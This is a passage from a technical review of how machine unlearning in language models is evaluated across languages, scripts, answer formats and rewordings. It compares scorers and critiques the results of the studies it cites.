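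The table also suggests how many correct answers exact match misses. Across all ten languages, the judge accepted 77 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers and exact match accepted 70 percent. For the reference model, the figures were 13 and 7 percent. If the judge is right, exact match misses about a tenth of the correct answers from the fine-tuned model, which has memorized the expected wording, and nearly half of those from the reference model, which has not. An unlearned model could resemble either one. If unlearning mainly disrupts the memorized wording, exact match will count correct but rephrased answers as forgotten.

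Embedding similarity is most useful as a warning. If a model's similarity score is much higher than the reference model's but its exact-match score is near zero, its answers are probably worth checking. Similarity can't show whether a particular answer is right, because wrong answers can also score high. For example, Lisbon and Porto are both Portuguese cities, and two dates a year apart are nearly the same text.

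### Testing whether one answer implies the other

An inference model checks for wrong details more directly. It predicts whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. "She was born in Porto" is close in meaning to "She was born in Lisbon", but neither entails the other.

Xiang and colleagues score their translated TOFU answers this way, using the multilingual model `xlm-roberta-large-xnli` to check whether the expected answer and the tested model's answer entail each other. They cite earlier research in which such models were useful for judging whether two generated texts mean the same thing. The scoring model's inference training covers 15 languages, including all five in their study, but it would be a doubtful choice for most of the Tensor's 174 pairings of language and script.

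Requiring entailment in both directions can reject answers that leak the fact. Suppose the expected answer is "Helena Vasqueira was born in Lisbon" and the model writes "Helena Vasqueira was born in Lisbon in 1962". The model's answer entails the expected one, but the expected answer does not entail the model's, because it leaves out the year. A two-way test would therefore mark the model's answer wrong even though it reveals more. For detecting leaks, entailment from the model's answer to the expected answer matters more. Testing only that direction accepts the answer with the year and still rejects "She was born in Portugal", which is true but doesn't give the city.

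The scorer may not be equally strict in every language. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 the facts in one language at a time and tested it in the same language before any unlearning. It scored 82 in Chinese, 90 in German, 93 in English, 95 in Russian and 99 in Turkish. Qwen is a Chinese model, so weak Chinese is an unlikely reason for the lowest score. The Chinese translations may be harder to learn, or the inference model may reject more correct answers in Chinese. A stricter scorer lowers the scores both before and after unlearning, which also shrinks the drop between them. Xiang and colleagues report forgetting as a drop in points, but their drops of 77 points in Chinese and 95 in Turkish may represent similar amounts of forgetting, since they are 94 and 96 percent of the starting scores.

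### How far to trust a judge model

A judge model is the most flexible scorer. It can accept a transliterated name or a local date format without an alias list, and its instructions can specify how to treat extra detail or a change of language. Skow and colleagues use the most detailed procedure. They divide each expected answer into separate facts, and Qwen3.5-27B decides whether the reply discloses each one fully, partly or not at all. The judge flags gibberish and wrong-language answers separately, and a disclosed fact counts even if the reply is flagged.

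The separate flags make it easier to tell forgetting from damage. In one test with Llama, Skow and colleagues changed the weight of each source language during unlearning. The share of answers disclosing everything fell from 31.8 to 26.3 percent, but the share of gibberish rose from 5.7 to 18.5 percent, which a single correctness score would not have shown.

Evidence that judges are accurate is thinner. In a 2025 study, Hwang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge in two ways. They gave it pairs of sentences with the same content in different languages, and it rarely labelled them different. That result alone is weak, because a judge that labelled every pair the same would also pass. They also compared the judge with exact match on Llama 2, which had stayed in the language of the question. The two methods gave the same score on forgotten facts in German, Chinese, Korean and Russian,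 and differed by about one answer in English (0.43 against 0.36). The judge was therefore also rejecting wrong answers. But those answers all followed a fixed sentence in the expected language, which makes them easier to judge than Qwen2's replies in Chinese to a Russian question. The study did not compare the judge with human ratings.

Skow and colleagues do make such a comparison. One person rated 192 facts without seeing the judge's ratings.

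| Label | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Judge's rate minus the human's (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact: none, partial or full | 81.8% | 0.64 | – |
| Answer discloses everything | 94.7% | 0.86 | −4.1 points (−9.9 to +0.4) |
| Answer discloses something | 88.6% | 0.77 | −11.4 points (−17.9 to −6.2) |

Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters agree, corrected for chance. It is 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Here, the judge and the human would have agreed by chance on about half of the facts. Their kappa was 0.64, meaning that their agreement beyond chance was 64 percent of the maximum possible.

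The judge is reliable for full disclosures but misses many partial ones. This matters for the Tensor's results, where about half of the disclosures are partial. With the source languages chosen by COVER, for example, the judge found full disclosure in 25.7 percent of Llama's answers and at least some disclosure in 50.3 percent. If the judge missed as much there as in the human comparison, the rate of at least some disclosure would be over 60 percent.

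That correction is only rough, because the answers in the comparison came from a smaller Llama model with one billion parameters. Half of them were also answers on which Qwen3.5-27B and a second judge, GPT-5.4, had disagreed, so the sample was probably harder to rate than typical answers.

Skow and colleagues don't state which languages the 192 facts were in. The written answers in their main comparison were in English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, and few people could rate all six. If the human rater read mostly English answers, a kappa of 0.64 is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy in Japanese, and even weaker evidence of its accuracy in low-resource languages, where other scorers are also weakest.

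Shao and colleagues leave the judge out of their main comparison because, they argue, its strictness may vary with the language, and this variation could be mistaken for a difference in forgetting. Suppose the true disclosure rate is 50 percent in both German and Swahili, but the judge recognizes 90 percent of the disclosures in German and 60 percent in Swahili. The reported rates would be 45 and 30 percent, and unlearning would appear to have worked better in Swahili.

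The objection is strong against raw rates but weaker against residual access. If the judge is equally strict with all three models in Swahili, its strictness cancels out, just as the unequal ROUGE-L scores do. Leaving the judge out also has a drawback, since exact match and ROUGE-L give no credit to a correct answer in the wrong language.

The greater danger is a judge whose accuracy differs between models. Fine-tuned models tend to repeat the expected sentence, which is easy to grade. Unlearned models produce more hints, mixed languages and broken sentences, and the Tensor's judge and the human disagreed most on partial disclosures. Suppose the fine-tuned model is right 80 percent of the time, the reference model 10 percent and the unlearned model 45 percent, which gives a residual access of 0.5. If the judge recognizes every correct answer from the first two models but only four in five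 from the unlearned model, the reported residual access drops to 0.37, about a quarter below the true value.

A human check can detect this if native speakers rate answers from all three models in each language, including extra answers that the judge flagged as mixed or garbled. The samples have to be fairly large. Fifty answers per language is too small a sample to detect differences of a few points between languages, because an observed agreement of 90 percent is then compatible with a true rate of about 79 to 96 percent.

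## Multiple choice compared with free answers

Multiple choice avoids most of the trouble of scoring written answers. If a model only has to pick option B, it doesn't matter how it would spell लिस्बन or which case ending it would give Лиссабон. But unlearning can affect a model's ability to pick an answer differently from its ability to produce one.

### What each format demands

| Format | Test item | What the model has to do |
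|---|---|---|
| Free answer | In which city was Helena Vasqueira born? | Produce the city |
| Fill in the blank | Helena Vasqueira was born in the city of ___. | Produce the city as the next words of a sentence |
| Multiple choice | The same question, with A. Madrid, B. Lisbon, C. Rome, D. Paris | Recognize the city and give its letter |
| True or false | Helena Vasqueira was born in Lisbon. | Judge a complete statement |

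Multiple-choice questions can reveal knowledge that free answers don't. For example, if unlearning has made Porto slightly more probable than Lisbon, a model will usually answer "Porto" to an open question, but it will probably choose Lisbon from a list that doesn't include Porto.

Multiple choice can also credit a model with knowledge it lacks, through lucky guesses or cues such as a Portuguese-sounding name or one option that is more specific than the rest. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found signs of such cues in TOFU. They made 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. The model then answered unseen questions more accurately. Feng and colleagues treat those questions as being about other people, which would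 mean the model had become better at picking facts about people it had never read about. However, there are ten questions per author, and any overlap in authors between the training and unseen questions would explain part of the improvement.

A multiple-choice answer also contains little information. Choosing among four options takes two bits, so the answers to 55 percent of the roughly 1,300 biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, amount to about 1,430 bits. A 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, so a prompt optimized to recover "forgotten" answers may itself contain them. Feng and colleagues tested this by tuning a prompt on a copy of Llama 3.2 that they had overfitted to the test questions. With that prompt, the original Llama's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. Some of the gain may have come from knowledge the original model had, since a prompt can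 also help a small model handle the format.

### Scoring the letter or the text

Researchers commonly read a model's multiple-choice answer in one of two ways. In letter scoring, they show the model the question and all the options, then take whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability of coming next. In text scoring, as Feng and colleagues define it, they show only the question, compute the average log probability of each option's tokens when that option follows the question, and take the option with the highest average.

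Letter scoring always produces an answer, even from a badly damaged model. If a model gives B a probability of 0.004 and each of the other letters 0.002, letter scoring counts B as its answer, although the model would write gibberish if it generated text freely.

A low letter score can be misleading too. Li and colleagues chose four-option questions for WMDP so that other researchers could score them automatically, and they reasoned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge. But Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 percent. Further training on five retain-set examples brought it back to 62.4 percent. Five examples of other material could hardly have taught the model that much biology, so it had probably kept much of the knowledge despite its low score.

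Feng and colleagues then found that this kind of recovery depends on how answers are scored. When they trained unlearned models further on retain-set material, letter scores returned to about their level before unlearning, but text scores for the same questions did not, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. A researcher would conclude from the letter scores that the knowledge had survived unlearning, but could conclude from the text scores that much of it was gone. With an optimized prompt, accuracy was also higher by letter (53.9 percent) than when the team checked what the model wrote (26.3 percent).

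In another experiment, Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest string of tokens that, when added to a question, would make Zephyr-7B answer correctly. They counted the search as a success if the string was shorter than a set limit. They compared three definitions of a correct answer on 100 questions from each part of WMDP.

| What counts as correct | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| The right letter is the most probable of the four | Slightly fewer successes | Slightly fewer successes |
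| The right letter is the most probable of all tokens | Far fewer | Far fewer |
| The model writes the text of the right option | Fewer in biology and cybersecurity | More than before unlearning |

By the last definition, NPO made the answers easier to extract. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for several formats side by side. This seems right, since a user might ask an open question or list candidate answers, and an unlearned model should not reveal the fact in either case.

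### The same facts in several formats

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) introduces ORT, a benchmark that measures how far forgetting carries over between formats. It covers 200 well-known real people. The multiple-choice questions test the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank questions, and the plain questions test the same facts as a version in which the model must spell out its answer one character at a time.

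Ye and colleagues compared five methods. Two of them, gradient ascent and NPO, used ordinary text about each person. Two others used question-answer pairs to train the model to refuse, either directly or with direct preference optimization (DPO). The fifth, their own ROCR, edits part of one layer so that the model treats the person as someone else, for example Stephen King as Donald Trump. The table shows how much the probability of the correct answer fell for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), in percent. The figures in parentheses are for people the model was supposed to remember.

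| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled-out answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 (8) | 49 (21) | 20 (8) | 15 (4) |
| NPO | 47 (6) | 53 (21) | 20 (7) | 17 (5) |
| Refusal training | 58 (48) | 34 (29) | 6 (5) | 19 (14) |
| DPO | 49 (33) | 27 (20) | 4 (1) | 12 (6) |
| ROCR | 71 (3) | 60 (8) | 24 (3) | 29 (2) |

On plain questions, refusal training suppressed answers about the people the model was supposed to forget, but it had nearly the same effect on answers about the people it was supposed to remember. The model seems to have learned mainly to refuse questions in that format. On multiple-choice questions, which look least like the training examples, it kept almost all its knowledge of both groups.

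Gradient ascent and NPO don't teach refusals, yet they also affected multiple choice much less than the matching blanks. Ye and colleagues argue that these methods lower the probability of particular tokens, such as "1947" for a year of birth, but not of the answer letter "B". The spelled-out answers support this explanation, because they express the same facts in different tokens and also fell much less. If the explanation is right, it probably applies to translation as well, since unlearning on English examples doesn't directly lower the probability of the tokens in लिस्बन (Lisbon) either.

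Part of the gap arises because the probability of a word in a blank can fall almost to zero, whereas a model that guesses among four letters still gives the right one a probability of about 25 percent. If ORT's questions have four options, gradient ascent removed 14 of the 46 points it could have removed, or 31 percent, which is still well below the 49 percent for blanks.

Multiple choice also resists unlearning when the unlearning examples include multiple-choice questions, so untouched answer letters can't be the whole explanation. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to remove claims that models had learned from scientific papers. For each claim, they generated two questions in each of four formats, including assertion-reason questions, in which the model judges two statements and whether one explains the other. They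 used half the questions for unlearning and the other half to test whether the claim itself was gone.

The table shows the percentage of wrong answers OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) gave on 170 computer science claims. Both methods also trained the model on material it was meant to retain.

| Method and questions | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Assertion-reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
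| Gradient difference, questions used for unlearning | 15.2 | 67.3 | 38.6 | 50.6 |
| Gradient difference, other half | 6.5 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 17.6 |
| NPO, questions used for unlearning | 5.1 | 34.7 | 19.7 | 18.8 |
| NPO, other half | 3.6 | 1.0 | 27.6 | 8.8 |

Before unlearning, the model got about 6 percent of the first half and 11 percent of the second half wrong, across all formats. After unlearning with gradient difference, its error rate on the second half was still about 11 percent. Unlearning had stopped the model from answering particular questions correctly but had not removed the claims from the model.

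Paul and colleagues take the 67 percent error rate on true-or-false questions as a sign of stronger forgetting, but a model that knew nothing would be wrong only about half the time. Their printed examples pair a true version of a claim with a false one. If most of the true versions were in the first half of the questions, a model that had only learned to answer "False" about these claims would make many errors there and none in the second half, as their model did. The fill-in-the-blank results also need care, because the printed items offer two phrases to choose from and so test recognition.

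In a smaller experiment, Paul and colleagues put the options of ten multiple-choice questions in all 24 possible orders. Accuracy fell from 94.6 percent before unlearning to 47.5 percent after, so neither the original knowledge nor its loss depended on the correct answer being in one position. In another small experiment, they wrote 50 open questions and found that the target answers became less probable after unlearning. They didn't score answers written by the model, so this is weak evidence about free answers.

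### Hiding an answer or removing it

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes removing a fact from obfuscation, which hides the fact by adding false ones. If researchers train a model on text that says Vasqueira was born in New York, the model may answer "New York" to an open question while retaining the link to Lisbon, the correct answer. It may still choose Lisbon from a list of cities.

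Sun and colleagues measure the difference with entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability the model gives each option. Entropy is 0 if the model gives one option a probability of 1. With five options, its maximum is ln 5 ≈ 1.61, when all are equally probable, and Sun and colleagues expect a value close to this if the model has forgotten the fact.

The study tested three methods on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), using facts about ten real people. It dropped one of them, NPO, after the open questions because NPO also damaged answers about people the model was supposed to remember. WHP+, an obfuscation method, trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name inserted. DF-MCQ, the study's own method, generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person and trains the model to give every option letter the same probability.

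| Measure | Before unlearning | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions refused | 0% | 9% | 93% |
| "Yes" when asked if the true answer is correct | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| "Yes" to wrong answers used in the obfuscation | 30% | 100% | 58% |
| "Yes" to other wrong answers | 48% | 100% | 66% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (guessing gives 20%) | 74% | 37% | 19% |
| Multiple-choice entropy | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |

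WHP+ answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question, so those results can't show which facts it retained. Counting only the questions whose correct answer is "yes" would suggest perfect recall. Multiple choice is more informative here, and WHP+ was right nearly twice as often as expected from random guessing. For one pair of people, it answered 28 of 39 questions correctly, compared with 19 for the original model.

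DF-MCQ's entropy of 1.61 is weaker evidence of forgetting than it appears, because the method directly trains the model to give each answer letter equal probability. Its refusals are better evidence because they also appear in a new format, although Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the person. The model still said "yes" somewhat more often to true answers than to wrong ones. This could be chance, since there were only 23 questions about true answers, or the model could be guessing from the person's name.

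Equal probabilities are also the wrong target for some facts. A reference model that has never read about Vasqueira might give Lisbon a probability of 0.5 because of her name, and 0.125 to each of four other cities. Its entropy would be 1.39, so a model with an entropy of 1.61 would have gone further than forgetting requires. Entropy can also miss remaining knowledge. A model that gave the right option 0.21 and the other four 0.1975 each would have an entropy that rounds to 1.61, but it would choose correctly every time. Evaluators should therefore compare both accuracy and entropy with the reference model's.

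### Adding an "I don't know" option

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) added "I don't know" as option E to WMDP's biology questions, so that a model that had forgotten a fact could choose it instead of guessing. Models unlearned with NPO and similar methods chose it often, but they chose E about as often when the team replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". When the team moved the option to a random position, NPO models chose "I don't know" 19.2 percent of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7 percent, both close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. The models had been avoiding A to D, or favoring E, regardless of E's text, so their frequent choice of "I don't know" isn't evidence that they recognized a gap in their knowledge.

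Gu and colleagues also varied the prompt. They describe six layouts, though their appendix has seven. Some change a line break or put "ONLY" in capitals, while others replace the option letters with lowercase ones or with words such as "alpha" and "mu". The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the "I don't know" rate across layouts.

| Model | Refuses open question | Refuses and stands by it when asked again | Chooses "I don't know" | Variation across layouts |
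|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 1.1 |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 8.8% | 12.1 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 19.3% | 22.7 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 7.2% | 2.2 |

ReVa, the team's own method, steers the model's internal representation of forgotten topics toward the representation it has when refusing. After either ReVa or refusal training, the model refused most open questions but rarely chose the equivalent option in multiple choice. After refusal training, the choice also depended heavily on the layout, so testing a single layout could give almost any impression of whether the model admits to not knowing.

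The wording of the extra option also matters. *PPU-Bench* (2026), which tests unlearning in models that also process images, requires its question generator to write one correct option, two plausible wrong ones of the same type, and either "I don't know" or "None of the above". A model that picks "I don't know" admits ignorance, whereas one that picks "None of the above" makes a false claim about the answer. If a model never picks the extra option and guesses randomly among the other three, it will be right a third of the time.

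### What changes outside English

In a translated item, case endings can give away the right option, as grammatical gender can in German. Suppose a Russian item reads "Хелена Васкейра родилась в ___" ("Helena Vasqueira was born in ___"), with the options Лиссабоне, Мадрид, Рим and Париж. Only Лиссабоне has the ending the sentence requires, perhaps because the translator saw the correct answer in a full sentence and the distractors in a list. Translation can also turn two options into the same word. If an English question about a childhood toy offers both a kite and a dragon, both may become *Drachen* in German. A reviewer who checks only the question and its correct answer would miss both faults, so translators need to see the whole item, and reviewers should check that every option fits the sentence and differs from the others.

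Option labels can also affect the results. Russian tests commonly use А, Б, В and Г, where the third letter looks like a Latin B. A program that converts look-alike characters to Latin would record the third option as the second, and one that only compares the probabilities of Latin A to D would miss the model's answer. In some scripts, a tokenizer may also split a label into several tokens, so the probability of the next token isn't the probability of the whole label. Using Latin letters in every language avoids these problems but makes the test less natural.

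Text scoring avoids labels, but its result depends on how many tokens each answer has. Suppose an unlearned model gives लिस्बन (Lisbon) a total probability of 0.05 over eight tokens and पोर्टो (Porto) 0.10 over three. The geometric mean probability per token is 0.69 for Lisbon and 0.46 for Porto. Scoring by this mean would count Lisbon as the model's answer, even though the model is twice as likely to write Porto.

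A model trained to refuse in English may write "I don't know" after a Hindi question, or refuse in a third language. Letter scoring ignores these refusals. In free answers, a refusal detector built for English will miss "Ich weiß es nicht" ("I don't know") and may mistake other sentences for refusals. The detector that Gu and colleagues use agrees well with a judge model on English replies, finding 90.6 percent of the refusals. However, one of its patterns is an opening "No". In Spanish, that kind of rule could flag "No nació en Oporto, sino en Lisboa" ("She was born not in Porto but in Lisbon") as a refusal, even though it reveals the fact.

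No published study appears to compare multiple choice with free answers on the same facts in several languages after unlearning. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) describes answer probabilities and judged free answers as the usual measures in multilingual unlearning. Shao and colleagues use multiple choice, with 900 questions in each of ten languages, only to test general reading ability. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) instead tests forgetting with professionally translated exam questions. The unlearning examples are 203 chemistry questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. However, the researchers also taught the model these questions in every test language, so a drop in accuracy could mean that it lost memorized answers but kept its knowledge of chemistry.

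General evaluations give only indirect evidence. In a test of Chinese culture, *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models scored highest on multiple choice and lowest on short answers. But its 456 multiple-choice questions and 29 short-answer questions covered different facts, so the short-answer questions may simply have been harder.

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) provides a better comparison, using the same cultural questions with and without answer options in eight languages. For Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), agreement between languages, corrected for chance, was 0.58 with options and 0.24 without. Without that correction, answers in different languages matched about 69 percent of the time with options and about 24 percent without. Some of the difference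 may come from scoring that failed to match free answers with the same meaning. The study measures consistency, not accuracy, and involves no unlearning, but its results suggest that multiple choice can make a model's knowledge look more uniform across languages than its free answers would.

A direct test would ask the fine-tuned, reference and unlearned models about each forgotten fact in both formats and every language. Researchers could create the second format by rewriting existing questions without changing what they ask, as *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) does with English and Chinese exam questions. Suppose the three models gave correct free answers to 60, 2 and 8 of 100 Hindi questions, respectively, and chose the right option for 90, 35 and 65. Residual access would be 0.10 for free answers and 0.55 for multiple choice. Hindi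 speakers would rarely get the fact by asking an open question, but they often would if they already had a short list of possible answers for the model to choose from.

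## Changing the wording or script of the question

A question's wording or script can change while its language and format stay the same. "In which city was Helena Vasqueira born?" can become "Tell me the city where Helena Vasqueira was born", and a Hindi speaker can type the Hindi version in Latin letters. A model that has lost the fact should fail on all of these versions.

### The same Hindi question in two scripts

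Skow and colleagues tested the effect of script in Hindi. For half of their runs, they wrote the questions in the unlearning examples in Devanagari, Hindi's native script, and for the other half they wrote the same questions in Latin letters (Romanized Hindi). The answers were always in Devanagari. They then asked every model both versions of each question.

One question asks which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. The table shows the likelihood of the correct answer before and after unlearning with Romanized questions.

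| Script of the test question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Romanized | 0.538 | Below 0.001 |
| Native | 0.984 | 0.955 |

Unlearning almost eliminated the answer to the Romanized question but barely affected the answer to the native-script one.

Skow and colleagues compute their averages using negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the likelihood of the answer. Each one-unit rise means p has fallen by a factor of about 2.7. In the example, it rises by at least 6.29 for the Romanized question and by 0.03 for the native one, so matching the script of the unlearning examples makes a difference of at least 6.26. The team made 16 runs, covering two model families, two random seeds, two unlearning methods and the two scripts. The average difference was 6.05 for SimNPO, which means it typically cut the likelihood about 420 times further when the scripts matched, and 8.26 for RMU, or about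 3,900 times further.

These averages don't show how much of a fact survives in the other script. If the likelihood falls to 0.001 with matching scripts and 0.4 with different ones, the difference is 6 units. It is also 6 units if the likelihoods are 0.0001 and 0.04, although the second model has lost most of its access in both scripts. Reporting the residual access for each script would distinguish the two cases. Each run also stopped after 100 updates, so longer training might have extended the forgetting.

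Skow and colleagues take the result as a sign that these methods suppress a form of the question instead of its meaning. A new script does change the tokens the model receives. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that, with one tokenizer built for Indian languages, Hindi takes 1.65 tokens per word in native script and 2.73 in Latin letters. But models can represent a sentence similarly in two scripts. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) compared the internal features that Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic activate in Gemma 3 models. The overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts, about 0.54 for a paraphrase in the same script and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The test had only 30 sets of sentences and involved no unlearning. Serbian is also a favorable case, because both scripts are common in everyday text.

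Forgetting carried over between scripts better in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, which used its own method, UNLEARN. In this experiment, the answers changed script along with the questions. The table gives the p-values, and a value above 0.1 counts as successful forgetting. Before unlearning, all were below 10⁻¹¹.

| Model and language | Unlearned and tested in native script | Unlearned in native, tested in Romanized | Unlearned in Romanized, tested in native | Unlearned and tested in Romanized |
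|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Hindi | 0.154 | 0.090 | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Llama 4, Hindi | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.085 | 0.267 |
| Aya 23, Hindi | 0.194 | 0.156 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Aya 23, Chinese | 0.124 | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.184 |
| Magistral, Chinese | 0.181 | 0.092 | 0.127 | 0.219 |

For each test script, unlearning in that script gave the higher p-value, but six of the ten tests across scripts still passed and the other four came close to passing. Mixtral is not in the table because its Chinese unlearning failed even without a change of script. These p-values can't be compared directly with the Tensor's likelihoods, but they suggest that the gap between scripts depends on the unlearning method.

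A model can score low in Latin letters without having forgotten the fact. In *Script Gap* (2025), five models that had not been through unlearning scored an average of 5.4 points lower on health questions when the same text was Romanized. The fine-tuned model in the Abera example also started much lower in Latin letters, at 0.538 against 0.984. Each script therefore needs its own scores from the fine-tuned and reference models.

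*The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83 percent of the Hindi messages were Romanized, so a test in native script alone would miss the way many people write. But these people type phrases like "aap kaise hain" ("how are you?") without the accents in the Tensor's formal transliteration. The Tensor's experiment doesn't show whether unlearning carries over to that everyday spelling.

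### Twenty-five types of rewording

The Tensor also covers changes of wording within English. Its 25 types of rewording come from an existing classification, the Extended Paraphrase Typology. Most make one kind of change, such as replacing "professions" with "occupations", moving a phrase or turning a question into a request. One type leaves the question unchanged as a control. GPT-5.4 wrote the rewordings from TOFU's questions and answers. Not every type suits every question, so the 4,000 questions produced 52,916 rewordings, about 13 each.

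Small changes in wording can affect the likelihood of the correct answer after unlearning. Skow and colleagues report a likelihood of 0.827 when the request began "Tell me the full name of the author", and 0.621 when it began "What is the full name" and gave the author's date and place of birth in the opposite order. They don't print the likelihoods before unlearning, so some or all of this gap may have existed already.

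The team ranked the types by comparing them in pairs on the facts they share. A type wins if the model gives the correct answer a higher likelihood when asked that type's question. The table shows average win rates over three model families, before and after unlearning with SimNPO.

| Type of change | Questions | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | 28 | 77.7% | 67.6% |
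| Subordinate clauses | 63 | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Question, statement or request | 100 | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Common synonym | 91 | 52.1% | 47.4% |
| Synonym that fits the context | 92 | 53.0% | 45.7% |
| Sentence or discourse structure | 89 | 37.3% | 44.2% |
| One word for several, or the reverse | 61 | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Active or passive voice | 26 | 38.8% | 43.0% |
| Word order | 80 | 37.6% | 41.7% |

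Modal-verb questions, which might use "could" in place of "can", rank first after unlearning in all three families. The simplest explanation is that they were already the easiest before unlearning, when they won 77.7 percent of comparisons. Their lead shrank after unlearning. The high starting rate may be due to the fact that changing a verb leaves most of the original question in place, and the fine-tuned model learned the answers from the original questions. Skow and colleagues don't test this explanation.

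The ranking also depends on few questions. The win rate over 28 independent coin tosses would typically differ from 50 percent by about nine points, and some pairs of types share only 12 questions. Agreement between the three model families is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three answered the same questions. Changes of format covered only six questions, too few to rank that type of change.

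The changes in win rate may be more informative than the ranking. After unlearning, win rates rose for all five types that rearrange the sentence and fell for the four that mainly replace words. One would expect this if unlearning acts most strongly on questions built like the ones in its examples. The gains are only four to seven points, though, and a win rate doesn't measure how much more likely the answer became.

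### Rewordings that made little difference

The CLLPU results suggest the opposite. Shao and colleagues wrote three rewordings of each fact's core question, which could differ in vocabulary and sentence structure but had to ask for exactly the same information. They used only the core questions for teaching and unlearning, so the rewordings were new to the model.

The average ROUGE-L score for the three rewordings differed from the core question's by −3.7 to +1.6 percentage points on the facts to forget, across all methods and both of the benchmark's settings. On the facts to keep, the difference reached 20.7 points in the source language. Shao and colleagues conclude that core questions measure forgetting reasonably well but can overstate how much retained knowledge a model can still use.

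### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Rewording may have changed the scores on the facts to forget so little because the models had little left to lose or recover. CLLPU's rewordings do affect a model on the retained facts, which it can still recall. On the facts to forget, every method had already pushed the average score below the reference model's, in the setting that has a reference model. A fairer test would compare rewordings at a checkpoint where about half the access to those facts remains.

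Strong forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because the Abera answer also fell below 0.001 for the Romanized question while staying at 0.955 for the native one. CLLPU's runs differ in that they also damaged many facts the model was supposed to keep, and this general damage may be how the forgetting reached the rewordings.

The benchmarks also measure different things. A fall in likelihood from 0.827 to 0.621 may leave the written answer unchanged, in which case ROUGE-L would show no effect. This could explain much of the contrast with the Tensor's English rewordings, but not the Hindi example, where the gap is wide enough to change what a model writes. The choice of measure may also explain why *TULIP* (2026) found that forget quality, which depends on probabilities, dropped sharply on TOFU's rephrased questions for NPO and SimNPO, both of which CLLPU also tested.

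Other unlearning methods are less sensitive to the same kind of rewording. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), which steers the model's internal activity while it answers, reports identical curves for original and paraphrased TOFU questions. TULIP's method, which intervenes on internal representations, also remained effective on reworded questions. The effect of rewording on one unlearning method therefore may not apply to others.

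"Paraphrase" covers changes of very different sizes. A new script replaces nearly every token in the question, whereas one of the Tensor's English types may replace only one word. *SAUL* (2026) sets stricter rules for its paraphrases of TOFU, which must use a new sentence structure and copy no more than three words in a row. CLLPU has no such limit, so some of its rewordings may stay close to the core question. The studies would be easier to compare if they reported the share of words or tokens that each rewording keeps.

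Differences between the models are a weaker explanation. CLLPU's model is about twice the size of the Tensor's Qwen and Llama models. In Karne's experiment, the overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, but the overlap between paraphrases fell slightly. Greater size might therefore reduce the effect of script without reducing the effect of wording. How a model learned the fact could also matter. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models taught a fact in several wordings generalize better to new prompts, and CLLPU's model learned each fact in ten languages.

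CLLPU's averages can also hide individual leaks. If one of three rewordings recovers the full answer for 24 of the 500 facts, and nothing else changes, the average rises by only 1.6 points. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by counting a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every rewording. The researchers used 15 paraphrases per question and asked each one again after three unrelated questions with their answers. After unlearning, this raised measured accuracy on the facts meant to be forgotten by up to 43 percent compared with asking once.

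This stricter test suits a privacy request, where one correct answer is enough to do harm. But it gives a model more chances to guess. A model with a 5 percent chance of guessing right on each of 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once 54 percent of the time, so the reference model has to answer the same set of questions.

### Using wording to judge a difference between languages

A translated question changes the wording as well as the language. To tell whether a gap between German and Hindi is large, researchers need to know how much the score varies when they reword the questions within German and within Hindi. Suppose they ask about every forgotten fact in four ways and obtain these values for residual access:

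| Way of asking | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Request ("Tell me …") | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Statement to complete | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Question with a different word order | 0.30 | 0.47 |
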